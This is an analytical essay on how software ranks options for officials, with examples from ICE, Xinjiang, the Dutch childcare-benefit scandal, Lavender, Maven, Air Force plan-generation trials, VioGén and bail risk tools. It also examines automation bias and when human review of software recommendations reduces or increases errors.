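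Both accounts may be true, because officers can filter the map in different ways. Filtering for final deportation orders gives them a list of individuals, while the broad category shows them roughly where immigrants live. One street might have 200 pins, ten of them for people ICE may deport, while another has 15 pins, all for such people. An officer who chooses by pin density will pick the first street, even if every address on the map is correct.

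J.B. also testified that the app could show 100 percent and be wrong, and that officers "still do your checks", according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Agents Bare Surveillance Tech Use in Deportation Frenzy*. His team had a verbal target of eight arrests a day. In Woodburn, Oregon, in October 2025, officers followed a van because its registered owner was on a target list, without confirming who was driving. They broke the van's windows and detained all seven people inside, according to El País's *El ICE usó cuotas de arrestos y tecnología de vigilancia en redadas* (2026). One of the seven had entered the country on a valid visa. The officers also used number-plate searches and tips from their field office, so the testimony doesn't show how much ELITE contributed to these arrests.

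Later reports concern who gets the data. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that newly hired officers could open ELITE before they had passed their background checks, and that the government had never published a privacy assessment for it. According to NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), health officials improperly gave ICE a file on millions of people in the public health-insurance programme, including legal residents. ICE was supposed to delete the file, but half a dozen users still had copies in July 2026. Palantir said it had deleted its own copy on the government's instructions. It is not known whether any addresses from the file reached officers through ELITE.

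### Simple rules in Xinjiang

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform shows how much harm fixed rules can do without sophisticated prediction. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) describes a police app connected to the platform, drawing on the work of researchers who obtained a copy and analyzed its code between January 2018 and February 2019. Many of the app's functions followed simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drove a car registered to another person. Other triggers included using an unusual amount of electricity, avoiding the front door and having a phone that went off the network. The app sent officers to visit people and gave the officers forms to fill in, so each visit added to the record. The researchers couldn't learn from the app's code everything that the central servers calculated.

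According to an internal government bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in a single week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64 percent) to "education and training", the official term for the detention camps, and detained 706 (under 3 percent) as criminal suspects. The government has presented its policing in Xinjiang as a precise campaign against terrorism, and the Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents fabricated.

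Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analysed a later leak, a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, and concluded that the programme selected Turkic Muslims arbitrarily. The reasons on the list included studying the Quran and repeatedly switching off a phone, so detecting such behaviour more accurately would not have helped these people.

### Nationality in the Dutch childcare-benefit model

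*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to choose which childcare-benefit applications its staff should check by hand. The model learned from past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and gave each new one a score between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring applications went to caseworkers, who were not told what had raised the score. One of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

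The tax authority defended its use of citizenship by arguing that foreign residents qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully. The Dutch data protection authority rejected that argument in 2020, found the practice discriminatory, and later imposed a fine. Checking residence status would have shown directly whether an applicant met the requirement, while using citizenship raised the scores of foreigners who were entitled to the benefit.

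Families suffered most from what officials did after the model scored them. Officials treated small errors as grounds to reclaim a whole year's benefit, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros, and the scandal brought down the government in January 2021. The model helped decide who faced the repayment rules, but it did not cause every family's ruin. Investigators also pursued whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, and the rules were harsh for everyone.

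Dutch journalists reported in late 2021 that the model had also given higher scores to people on low incomes. Low earners receive larger childcare benefits, so mistakes in their claims cost the state more. The larger sums might justify some extra checks, but a score that combines the money at stake with the chance of an error can make poor parents look less honest than rich ones. In May 2022 the government acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority, after investigations of a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

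### Lavender and the meaning of "operative"

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to find members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. Their account rests on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, who said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. The number depended on the cutoff score the army chose, and the officers described constant pressure for more targets. The army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and judged about 90 percent of them correct. Officers then reviewed individual names only briefly.

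If 10 percent of the 37,000 names were wrong, the software would have wrongly marked 3,700 people as militants. Gaza had about 2.3 million inhabitants, so that is fewer than two in every thousand people who were not militants. This rate is low by the usual standards of such software, and militants were common enough in Gaza for most of the list to be right. But an error could lead to the bombing of a family's home.

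The 90 percent figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. They tested whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, which ran Gaza's civil administration as well as an armed wing. One officer said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run interior security ministry, such as civil-defence workers, whom he did not regard as fighters. A model trained on such labels will flag similar people, and a check that uses an equally loose definition will count them as correct.

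The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the army may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently under international law.

The Guardian then drew attention to a 2023 talk in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described a tool that starts from known members of a group and finds others who resemble them. He said the army had used it in the 2021 Gaza fighting and that people still made the decisions. His description is hard to reconcile with the denial that the army predicts who is a terrorist, although he did not call the tool Lavender. No outside investigator has examined Lavender's code, its training data or the sample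 behind the 90 percent figure.

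## Producing and ranking the options an official sees

The software shows Jana Novak's caseworker three options and recommends suspending payment. Months earlier, a project team at the city chose those options and wrote the formula that ranks suspension first.

### How the city ended up with three buttons

The team began by listing five things a caseworker could do about a doubtful claim: suspend the payment, write to the claimant for documents, phone her, close the case, or take the disputed money from her bank account. The list did not include asking staff at the residents' register to check their entry, because nobody thought of it.

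The team then filtered the list, deleting the bank-account option because the law requires a court order for it. It also deleted the phone call, because a call takes twenty minutes of staff time and leaves no document in the file. This second deletion was a policy choice, since it put saving staff time ahead of the claimant's interest in a quick correction.

Next, the team rated each action from 0 to 10 for speed, meaning how soon the city stops paying money it may not owe, and for avoiding harm to the claimant. It weighted speed at 0.6 and avoiding harm at 0.4, so suspension scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6. The table includes the phone call, an option the caseworker never sees.

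| Action | Speed | Avoiding harm | Total at 0.6 and 0.4 | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: suspend payment | 9 | 3 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| D: phone the claimant | 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 7.0 |
| B: ask for documents | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| C: close the case | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

A caseworker who thinks the city gives speed too much weight can redo the sum with equal weights. Among the actions on her screen, the request for documents then ranks first, by 6.5 to 6.0. The phone call would have scored 7.0, but she never learns this because it isn't on her screen.

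The filter matters more than the weights. If the phone call stays on the list, no choice of weights puts the request for documents first. The call ranks first when the weight on speed is below about 0.58, and suspension ranks first above that. The ratings are also rough guesses. If the team had rated the call 5 for speed, it would have scored 7.0 under the city's own weights and ranked above suspension.

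Adding up points also means that enough speed can make up for any amount of harm. The team could have set a minimum score of 4 for avoiding harm, which would have ruled out suspension however fast it was. Whether to allow this trade-off or set a minimum is a political decision, but in this city the people who wrote the formula decided it.

The team still had to choose what happens by default if the caseworker does nothing. If the payment stops automatically after five days, a claimant can lose her benefit because the caseworker was ill, without any official having decided her case. The screen's design can also affect the caseworker's choice. If it shows only the order of the options, the caseworker can't see how close the scores of 6.6 and 6.2 are. Suspending the payment may also take one click, while requesting documents requires a form.

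The city doesn't need to show every possible action. A caseworker with twenty files can't consider dozens of actions for each, and paper forms restricted caseworkers' choices long before software did. But the city could keep a list of deleted actions with the reasons, so that she would know if somebody had considered a phone call, for example. The screen could also show which action would come first under other weights.

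### The risk tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed an option in this way from decisions about detention. When ICE officers arrest someone, they often have to decide whether to hold the person until an immigration judge can review the detention. In 2013 ICE began using the Risk Classification Assessment, software that rates how likely people are to abscond and how dangerous they are, and then recommends what to do.

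According to Judge Hellerstein's (2020) ruling in Velesaca v. Decker, *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, the tool could originally recommend release, release on bond or detention without bond, or refer the decision to a supervisor. The plaintiffs alleged that ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017, leaving detention as the only substantive recommendation.

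An ICE spokesman confirmed the 2017 change to Reuters a year later and said officers could always override a recommendation to detain, according to The Daily Beast's *Is ICE's 'Risk Tool' Sentencing Innocents to COVID-19 Death?* The department's inspector general had already criticized the earlier version in 2015 as "not effective in determining which aliens to release". *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020), the first study to make the tool's method public, argues that political preferences drove the recommendations.

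David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, analysed ICE's New York records for the plaintiffs. The table combines his figures for release and bond:

| Period | All cases: released or given bond | Cases the tool rated low on both risks: released or given bond |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 3,946 of 13,532 (29%) | 409 of 874 (47%) |
| 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 113 of about 6,800 (under 2%) | 12 of 322 (4%) |

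The last column shows that in the later period, the software still rated 322 people as unlikely to flee and unlikely to be dangerous. It no longer recommended release for people with low scores, and ICE detained 310 of the 322 without bond.

But the decline began before the software changed. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of the same policy, found that officers began departing from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, about four months before ICE changed it. The new version brought the recommendations into line with what officers were already doing. It also meant that officers had to justify releasing people rather than detaining them, since the tool no longer recommended release and detaining everyone never required an override.

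ICE denied that its New York office had a policy against release. It said supervisors considered each case individually, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 financial year involved people with a conviction or pending charges. Hellerstein replied that ICE had not claimed this share rose sharply around 2017, so the share could not explain a sudden fall in releases. He found that the plaintiffs would probably prove the policy existed, and barred the office from applying stricter standards than it had used before 6 June 2017.

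The judge's order covered the office's practices but did not specifically require ICE to restore the old recommendations. In December 2020, the plaintiffs' lawyers at the New York Civil Liberties Union told the court that ICE was still using the tool as modified in 2017, and that this version classed significantly more people as risks (NYCLU, 2020). The case later ended in a settlement that secured a right to a fair release assessment, according to the Bronx Times article *Bronx Defenders secure settlement with ICE to end its secret practice*.

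### What Maven proposes and who approves it

In Palantir's Maven Smart System, the options are possible targets and the forces that could strike them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes Maven as combining drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to Maven in 2024.

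Maven's image-recognition models search pictures and put a yellow box around possible targets, and human analysts check the labels. An object the models miss becomes a candidate only if someone finds it another way. In older tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. It was less accurate outside the desert settings that dominated its training data.

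Once a user selects a target, the software proposes and ranks forces that could strike it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare these forces by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS says Maven also brings information about civilians into the same interface, but does not list harm to civilians among the criteria for comparing forces. A force that ranks first on fuel and distance may not be the one that endangers the fewest people.

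Formally, people approve each strike. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that Maven carries a strike request through the chain of command for approval. Intelligence analysts, targeting specialists and military lawyers have traditionally also been involved in the steps before a strike.

Probasco also made the best-known claim about Maven's efficiency. She writes that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, needed roughly 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The claim has no footnote, and her research consisted mainly of interviews and a visit to a development exercise. CSIS later repeated the claim as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity.

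The comparison is between 2,000 people in a wartime operation and a cell of 20 in exercises where units fired at practice targets. It also doesn't define "performance", so readers can't tell whether the smaller cell chose targets as accurately or only as fast. It therefore doesn't show that 20 people can do everything 2,000 did in a war, though the saving in labor may still be large, because collecting data from separate systems used to take up most of analysts' time. Army leaders hoped that units could eventually choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per target if they shared the work equally.

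In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, meaning an approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. For the 2027 financial year, the department has asked Congress for a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, so the figure does not show what Maven alone will cost.

NATO uses its version for similar tasks. An unnamed alliance official said it can search satellite images for a target, propose a weapon, calculate how much ammunition the strike needs and draft an order to replace it, according to iPress' *До побачення, Palantir*, a Ukrainian account of Politico's reporting.

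### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and CSIS says Maven helped make that pace possible.

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The most detailed account comes from officials involved in it, who spoke anonymously to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said a database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although the school had been separated from the neighbouring base by about 2017. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven's output listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such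 lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but Maven did much of the work in minutes.

One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Data-integration platforms are supposed to close this kind of gap. Some Central Command staff also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why they expected this, and Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its flaws. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to rule it out.

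Officials have blamed the software to different degrees. In March, people familiar with the inquiry thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology, according to Samaa TV's *US probe finds targeting mistake behind Iran school strike*. By September, the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times listed overreliance on AI among several causes. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's report that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

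These accounts do not show that a ranking error caused the strike. A clerk with a paper list could have chosen the same site from the same wrong database entry. But the faster process left less time for somebody to notice the wrong entry, and staff who believed the software checked old intelligence had less reason to check it themselves. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

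United Nations investigators concluded that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the site was a military target, and found reasonable grounds to call the attack a war crime. The duty to verify applies whether or not Maven is used. Pentagon officials planned to withhold their own report until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Bills in both houses of Congress would force its release.

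### Thousands of plans in an hour

In 2025, the US Air Force tested whether software could produce whole plans, which the military calls courses of action. A plan might set out which aircraft should strike which targets, in what order and by what route. The experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), took place in Las Vegas. In the first, in April, military staff and software developers spent two weeks building prototypes together, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

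The second experiment, in the summer, compared software with human-only teams. The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as the teams, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The software had only two weeks of development, and the Air Force rated its accuracy on par with people's. In one case only 70 percent of recommendations were valid, though the Air Force said a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that Major General Robert Claude also acknowledged that not all of the plans would have worked.

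If 70 percent of the plans generated for a problem were valid, 90 out of 300 would fail. A planner who needed two minutes to check each plan would spend ten hours on all 300. In practice she would look at the first few, so the software's ranking would determine which plans got any human attention. The 300 plans may also be minor variations on one idea, in which case the commander has less choice than 300 distinct plans would offer.

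A third experiment followed in September. Six developers supplied tools, and the human planners came from the US, Canada and Britain, according to Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners in Advanced Battle Management* (2026), a blog. The tasks included planning air strikes, rerouting aircraft after damage to a base and defending a disabled ship. U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives these results:

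| | Time to produce plans | Plans judged viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Software | under 1 minute | 97% (best system) |
| Human planners | about 19 minutes | 48% |

The 97 percent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure is for human planners in general. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average team, or the best tool with the best team. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) also reports that Air Force training does not usually cover this kind of scenario. The planners may therefore do better on familiar problems.

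These are also the Air Force's own initial results, from exercises without a real enemy. They are good evidence that software can quickly draft plans that meet stated limits on fuel, time and risk, but weaker evidence about war, where some of those limits will be wrong. The planners in Las Vegas did not have to check whether information about a target was current or came from a nine-year-old database entry.

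### What language models add

The options described so far came from lists or formulas that somebody wrote, but a large language model can propose an action that isn't on any list. It can also answer questions in ordinary language and explain its proposals. Novak's caseworker could ask one what to do about the claim and get three suggestions with reasons, perhaps including the phone call that the project team deleted.

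Maven has used Anthropic's Claude models for such work, although the Pentagon has since told its suppliers to remove them. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Other tools in Maven let users set up assistants or build functions around a language model without writing code. An unnamed official quoted by CSIS estimated that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold speedup from image recognition, but the estimate does not cover whether the targets are correct.

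Language models also make errors that a simple formula does not. The formula for Novak's claim always gives the same order for the same ratings. A language model usually generates text partly at random, so its options may change from one run to the next. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot which military documents it could usefully summarise. When they repeated the conversation on another day, the suggestions had changed for no apparent reason. Copilot's first answers also confidently recommended language models for military simulations. It took further questioning to get an answer acknowledging that the models produce incorrect information.

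Their version of Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model several generations old by 2026, so the study can't show how often current models make such mistakes. Models also invented content in the Air Force's own, more recent tests, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. In a benefits office, a model might cite a rule that doesn't exist or propose a payment plan the city doesn't offer.

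A language model also makes the weights harder to find. Anyone with access to the city's formula can see that speed counts for 0.6. An instruction to the model such as "recover overpayments promptly" may have a similar effect, but nobody can tell from the instruction how large that effect is. The model may also write a convincing case for suspending Novak's payment that mentions the parking permit and leaves out the doubtful match. Whether caseworkers notice such omissions depends on how they treat recommendations in general.

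The city can catch some of these errors with ordinary software. It can reject any proposed action that is not on an approved list, check every cited rule against the regulations, and run the model several times to see whether its advice changes. These checks only examine what the model has written, so they will not add the phone call if the model never suggests it. If the approved list is the one the project team drew up, which omits the call, the software will reject the call even when the model does suggest it.

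## How officials respond to recommendations

Jana Novak's caseworker is the last person who can stop a wrong suspension before it takes effect. Agencies often point to this kind of human review when critics worry about faulty software, and many laws require it. But it protects claimants only if caseworkers override wrong recommendations much more often than right ones.

Automation bias can stop her from doing this. She might suspend Novak's payment even though the file contains a letter proving that the second adult has moved out. Researchers call this an error of commission. An error of omission occurs when an official overlooks a problem because the software raised no alert. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is known to be more reliable. Officials may also show selective adherence, following advice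 when it fits what they already believed and ignoring it when it doesn't.

Both over-reliance and distrust have killed people in air defence. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which errors in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. Established practice had been to leave the system on its automated settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

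### When review makes decisions worse

Suppose the city's software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Officials override 30 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. They correct 30 errors and leave 70, but they also turn 45 right recommendations into wrong decisions. The city ends up with 115 errors, compared with 100 if officials had accepted every recommendation.

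The general formula for the final error rate is

E = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong recommendations that officials override, and f is the share of right recommendations that they override. Review reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f. When the software is wrong 10 percent of the time, officials have to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. In the example they are only six times as likely.

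The table keeps the officials the same and changes the software:

| Software's error rate | Error rate after review (c = 30%, f = 5%) | Highest f at which review breaks even (c = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 11.5% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 18.0% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 24.5% | 12.9% |

These officials improve on inaccurate recommendations but make accurate ones worse, so a city that replaces a crude formula with an accurate one may find that its reviewers start to do harm without changing their habits. Their habits may also get worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of experiments in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a tool was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

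The formula assumes that an official who rejects a wrong recommendation then does the right thing. Novak's caseworker has three buttons, so she could rightly refuse to suspend the payment but then wrongly close the case. Where this can happen, c should count only the overrides that end in the right action.

The formula also counts all errors as equally harmful. Suppose a wrongful suspension does four times as much harm as letting an overpayment continue. The 30 wrongful suspensions that officials prevent would have done 120 units of harm, while the 45 overpayments they let through do 45. Review then does more good than harm, even though it increases the number of errors. An agency needs c, f and some judgment of how harmful each kind of error is to tell whether its reviewers help, and hardly any agency publishes c or f.

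### The 95 percent figure from Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence to women who have reported a violent partner. An officer fills in a fixed questionnaire from the woman's answers, and a formula assigns one of five risk levels, which largely determines her protection. At the lowest levels officers discreetly check on her from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button.

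Spanish police can manually raise the risk level that the VioGén system assigns in gender violence cases, but they keep the automatic result about 95 percent of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces this figure to a 2014 study. Spanish officials gave The New York Times much the same figure a decade later, in an investigation that The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concluded that police were in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm.

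The acceptance rate alone can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't show whether officers change the right levels. Suppose 10 of every 100 women get a level that is too low, and officers raise the level for five women, so the acceptance rate is 95 percent. If all five are among the ten, the number of errors falls from 10 to 5. If the officers pick the five at random, on average they fix 0.5 errors and make 4.5 new ones, which raises the total to 14.

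About 8 percent of the women VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those it rated at low risk later reported being harmed again, according to the interior ministry. The New York Times looked at a judicial review of 98 killings and found that 55 of the women had been rated at one of these two levels. These figures show that a lot can depend on whether an officer raises a score, but not how many of the 55 files contained evidence that should have led an officer to do so. If most women get low scores, many of the killings will be in that group even if the formula helps predict risk.

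Eticas also found that officers raised scores less often when they felt overworked, according to the auditors' summary in the AI Incident Database. The ministry had refused to let Eticas audit the system from inside. Ministry sources then told elDiario.es, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the report lacked rigour because it relied on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments since 2007. That objection is fair for general claims about what women experienced or how workload affects officers, but it is weaker against the 95 percent figure, which officials confirmed themselves.

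### Screeners who caught faulty scores

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania is a rare case that shows how officials act when their software is broken. Call workers there decide whether a report of child neglect or abuse should lead to an investigation. From August 2016 they also saw a risk score from 1 to 20. If the software put a child's risk of being taken into care at 18 or higher, it labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

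A technical fault often made the software read past records as zero, so some scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the decisions on 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, leaving out cases in which workers had no discretion.

Workers used the tool. After it arrived, they still investigated about 45 percent of reports, but more of the high-risk cases and fewer of the others. They also often departed from it, investigating 66 percent of the cases with a mandatory label and only 57 percent of those whose label was wrong. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more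 than half of the first group and 15 percent of the second. Workers did less well with scores that were too high, which they seemed to notice only at the top of the scale.

Workers overrode 43 percent of the wrong mandatory labels, but also 34 percent of all mandatory labels, so they were not much more likely to override a wrong one. Some overrides of correctly calculated scores were probably good decisions, because the score covers one kind of risk, while a worker also knows what the caller said and whether somebody visited the family last month. After the tool's launch, the share of investigations that ended without services for the family fell from 63 to 56 percent, which suggests that the workers and the tool together chose somewhat better cases than the workers had chosen alone.

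De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the workers' success partly to their circumstances. The workers had the access and time to check the original records, which contained the facts that the software had misread, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. Someone hired in 2018 might never have judged a case without a score. The researchers examined past decisions and did not vary these conditions, so they can't show which mattered most.

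### Judges who see a risk score

Randomised trials can test whether advice improves decisions, and Kosuke Imai of Harvard and his colleagues have run several with American judges. The judges decide whether a newly arrested person must deposit money, called cash bail, or may go free on a promise to return. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that dozens of jurisdictions use, takes the person's age and eight facts about their criminal record and scores their risk of missing court, being arrested again and being arrested for a violent offence. A local formula converts the scores into a recommendation. In the trials, judges saw the recommendation only in randomly chosen cases.

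Researchers running these trials cannot observe what a person would have done if the judge had released him instead of demanding bail, but they can still estimate whether advice leads to more correct decisions. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without advice, judges release 700, of whom 100 commit offences. With advice, they release 750, of whom 110 commit offences. The number of people who would stay out of trouble if released is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Judges release 640 such people with advice and 600 without it, so advice spares 40 more of them from bail and leads to 10 more wrong releases. The net gain is 30 correct decisions, however many people in each group would have stayed out of trouble.

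*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 hearings from a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and found that giving the judge a tool's recommendations did not change the judge's rate of wrong decisions. Following the recommendations in every case would have produced worse results than the judge's own decisions, mainly because more people who would not have offended would have been required to post bail.

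Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report a larger trial in four counties in Utah, with 9,855 cases. There the judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. The table sets the two trials side by side, using percentages worked out from their published counts and shares:

| Where judges and the tool disagreed | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County: tool recommended bail, judge released | 57% | 48% |
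| Dane County: tool recommended release, judge required bail | 15% | 11% |
| Utah: tool recommended against simple release, judge released | 15% | 16% |
| Utah: tool recommended release, judge required bail | 80% | 72% |

Dane County's judge was more lenient than the tool, and Utah's judges were much harsher. Seeing the tool's advice moved their decisions a little towards it, but they mostly kept to their own standards, which is hard to describe as automation bias. When Utah's judges saw a recommendation to release someone, they still demanded bail nearly three-quarters of the time.

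Overriding the tool isn't clearly a sign of aversion to it either. Among people in Utah whom the tool would have released, 14.8 percent of those who had to post bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 11.8 percent of those released by a judge who had seen its advice. The judges may have recognised people who were slightly riskier than their scores indicated. But bail can change what people do, so we can't tell from these raw rates whether the judges or the tool was right.

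Imai and colleagues also argue that such scores estimate what a person will do if released, when a judge needs to know whether bail would change that person's behavior. Some people would offend either way, and detention may make others more likely to offend. A judge therefore has a good reason to override an accurate score and release a high-risk defendant when bail would not make that defendant less likely to offend.

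*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, finds that decision aids have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing so far. It also finds large gaps in what researchers know about how responses differ from judge to judge.

### Following the advice one already agrees with

Judges who keep to their own standard will accept many recommendations because they would have made the same decisions anyway. Dutch researchers tested this with police officers and a realistic mock-up of a predictive-policing system. *‘Just like I thought’* reports that the officers followed recommendations that fitted their professional intuition, and that explaining the recommendations had no effect on how much the officers trusted them.

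Officials who judge recommendations by their own beliefs may catch a bad one that looks odd to them. But they will accept one that repeats their own mistake, and they may reject a correct one that contradicts it. This is a reason to doubt that fair software will make biased officials fairer.

In 2023, public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments that distinguished automation bias, the tendency to defer to algorithms, from the tendency to follow advice that matches stereotypes. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of their performance that contradicted other evidence about them. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, 605 participants gave the algorithm's advice no more weight than the expert's. The second, with 904 people, found the same,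 but participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This effect did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human predictions.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed no automation bias and, this time, no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare-benefit scandal, then still recent, had made the civil servants alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal. The civil servants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

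Real court records show a similar pattern. In a study of bail in Kentucky, summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The racial gap in detention grew after the tool was introduced, partly because of these overrides and partly because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more. In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers' use of the score did not widen the gap between Black and white children.

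Selective adherence complicates the formula because c and f can then differ between groups of citizens. If a caseworker catches half of the wrong suspensions among people with Dutch names but a tenth among people with Turkish names, an average of 30 percent hides how little review protects the second group.

### Cadets, the public and enemy aircraft

Military officers usually have less time to decide than judges. Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries take advice under time pressure. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then got advice, which could be right or wrong, from what they believed was an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

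How often people took the algorithm's advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience changed their answer about 20 percent of the time, those in the middle about 25 percent and those with the most about 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence in the technology, which fades as people learn where it fails. But the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants had also identified only 53 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

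Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the other group. These percentages seem to be out of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. In the regression that covers only wrong advice, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

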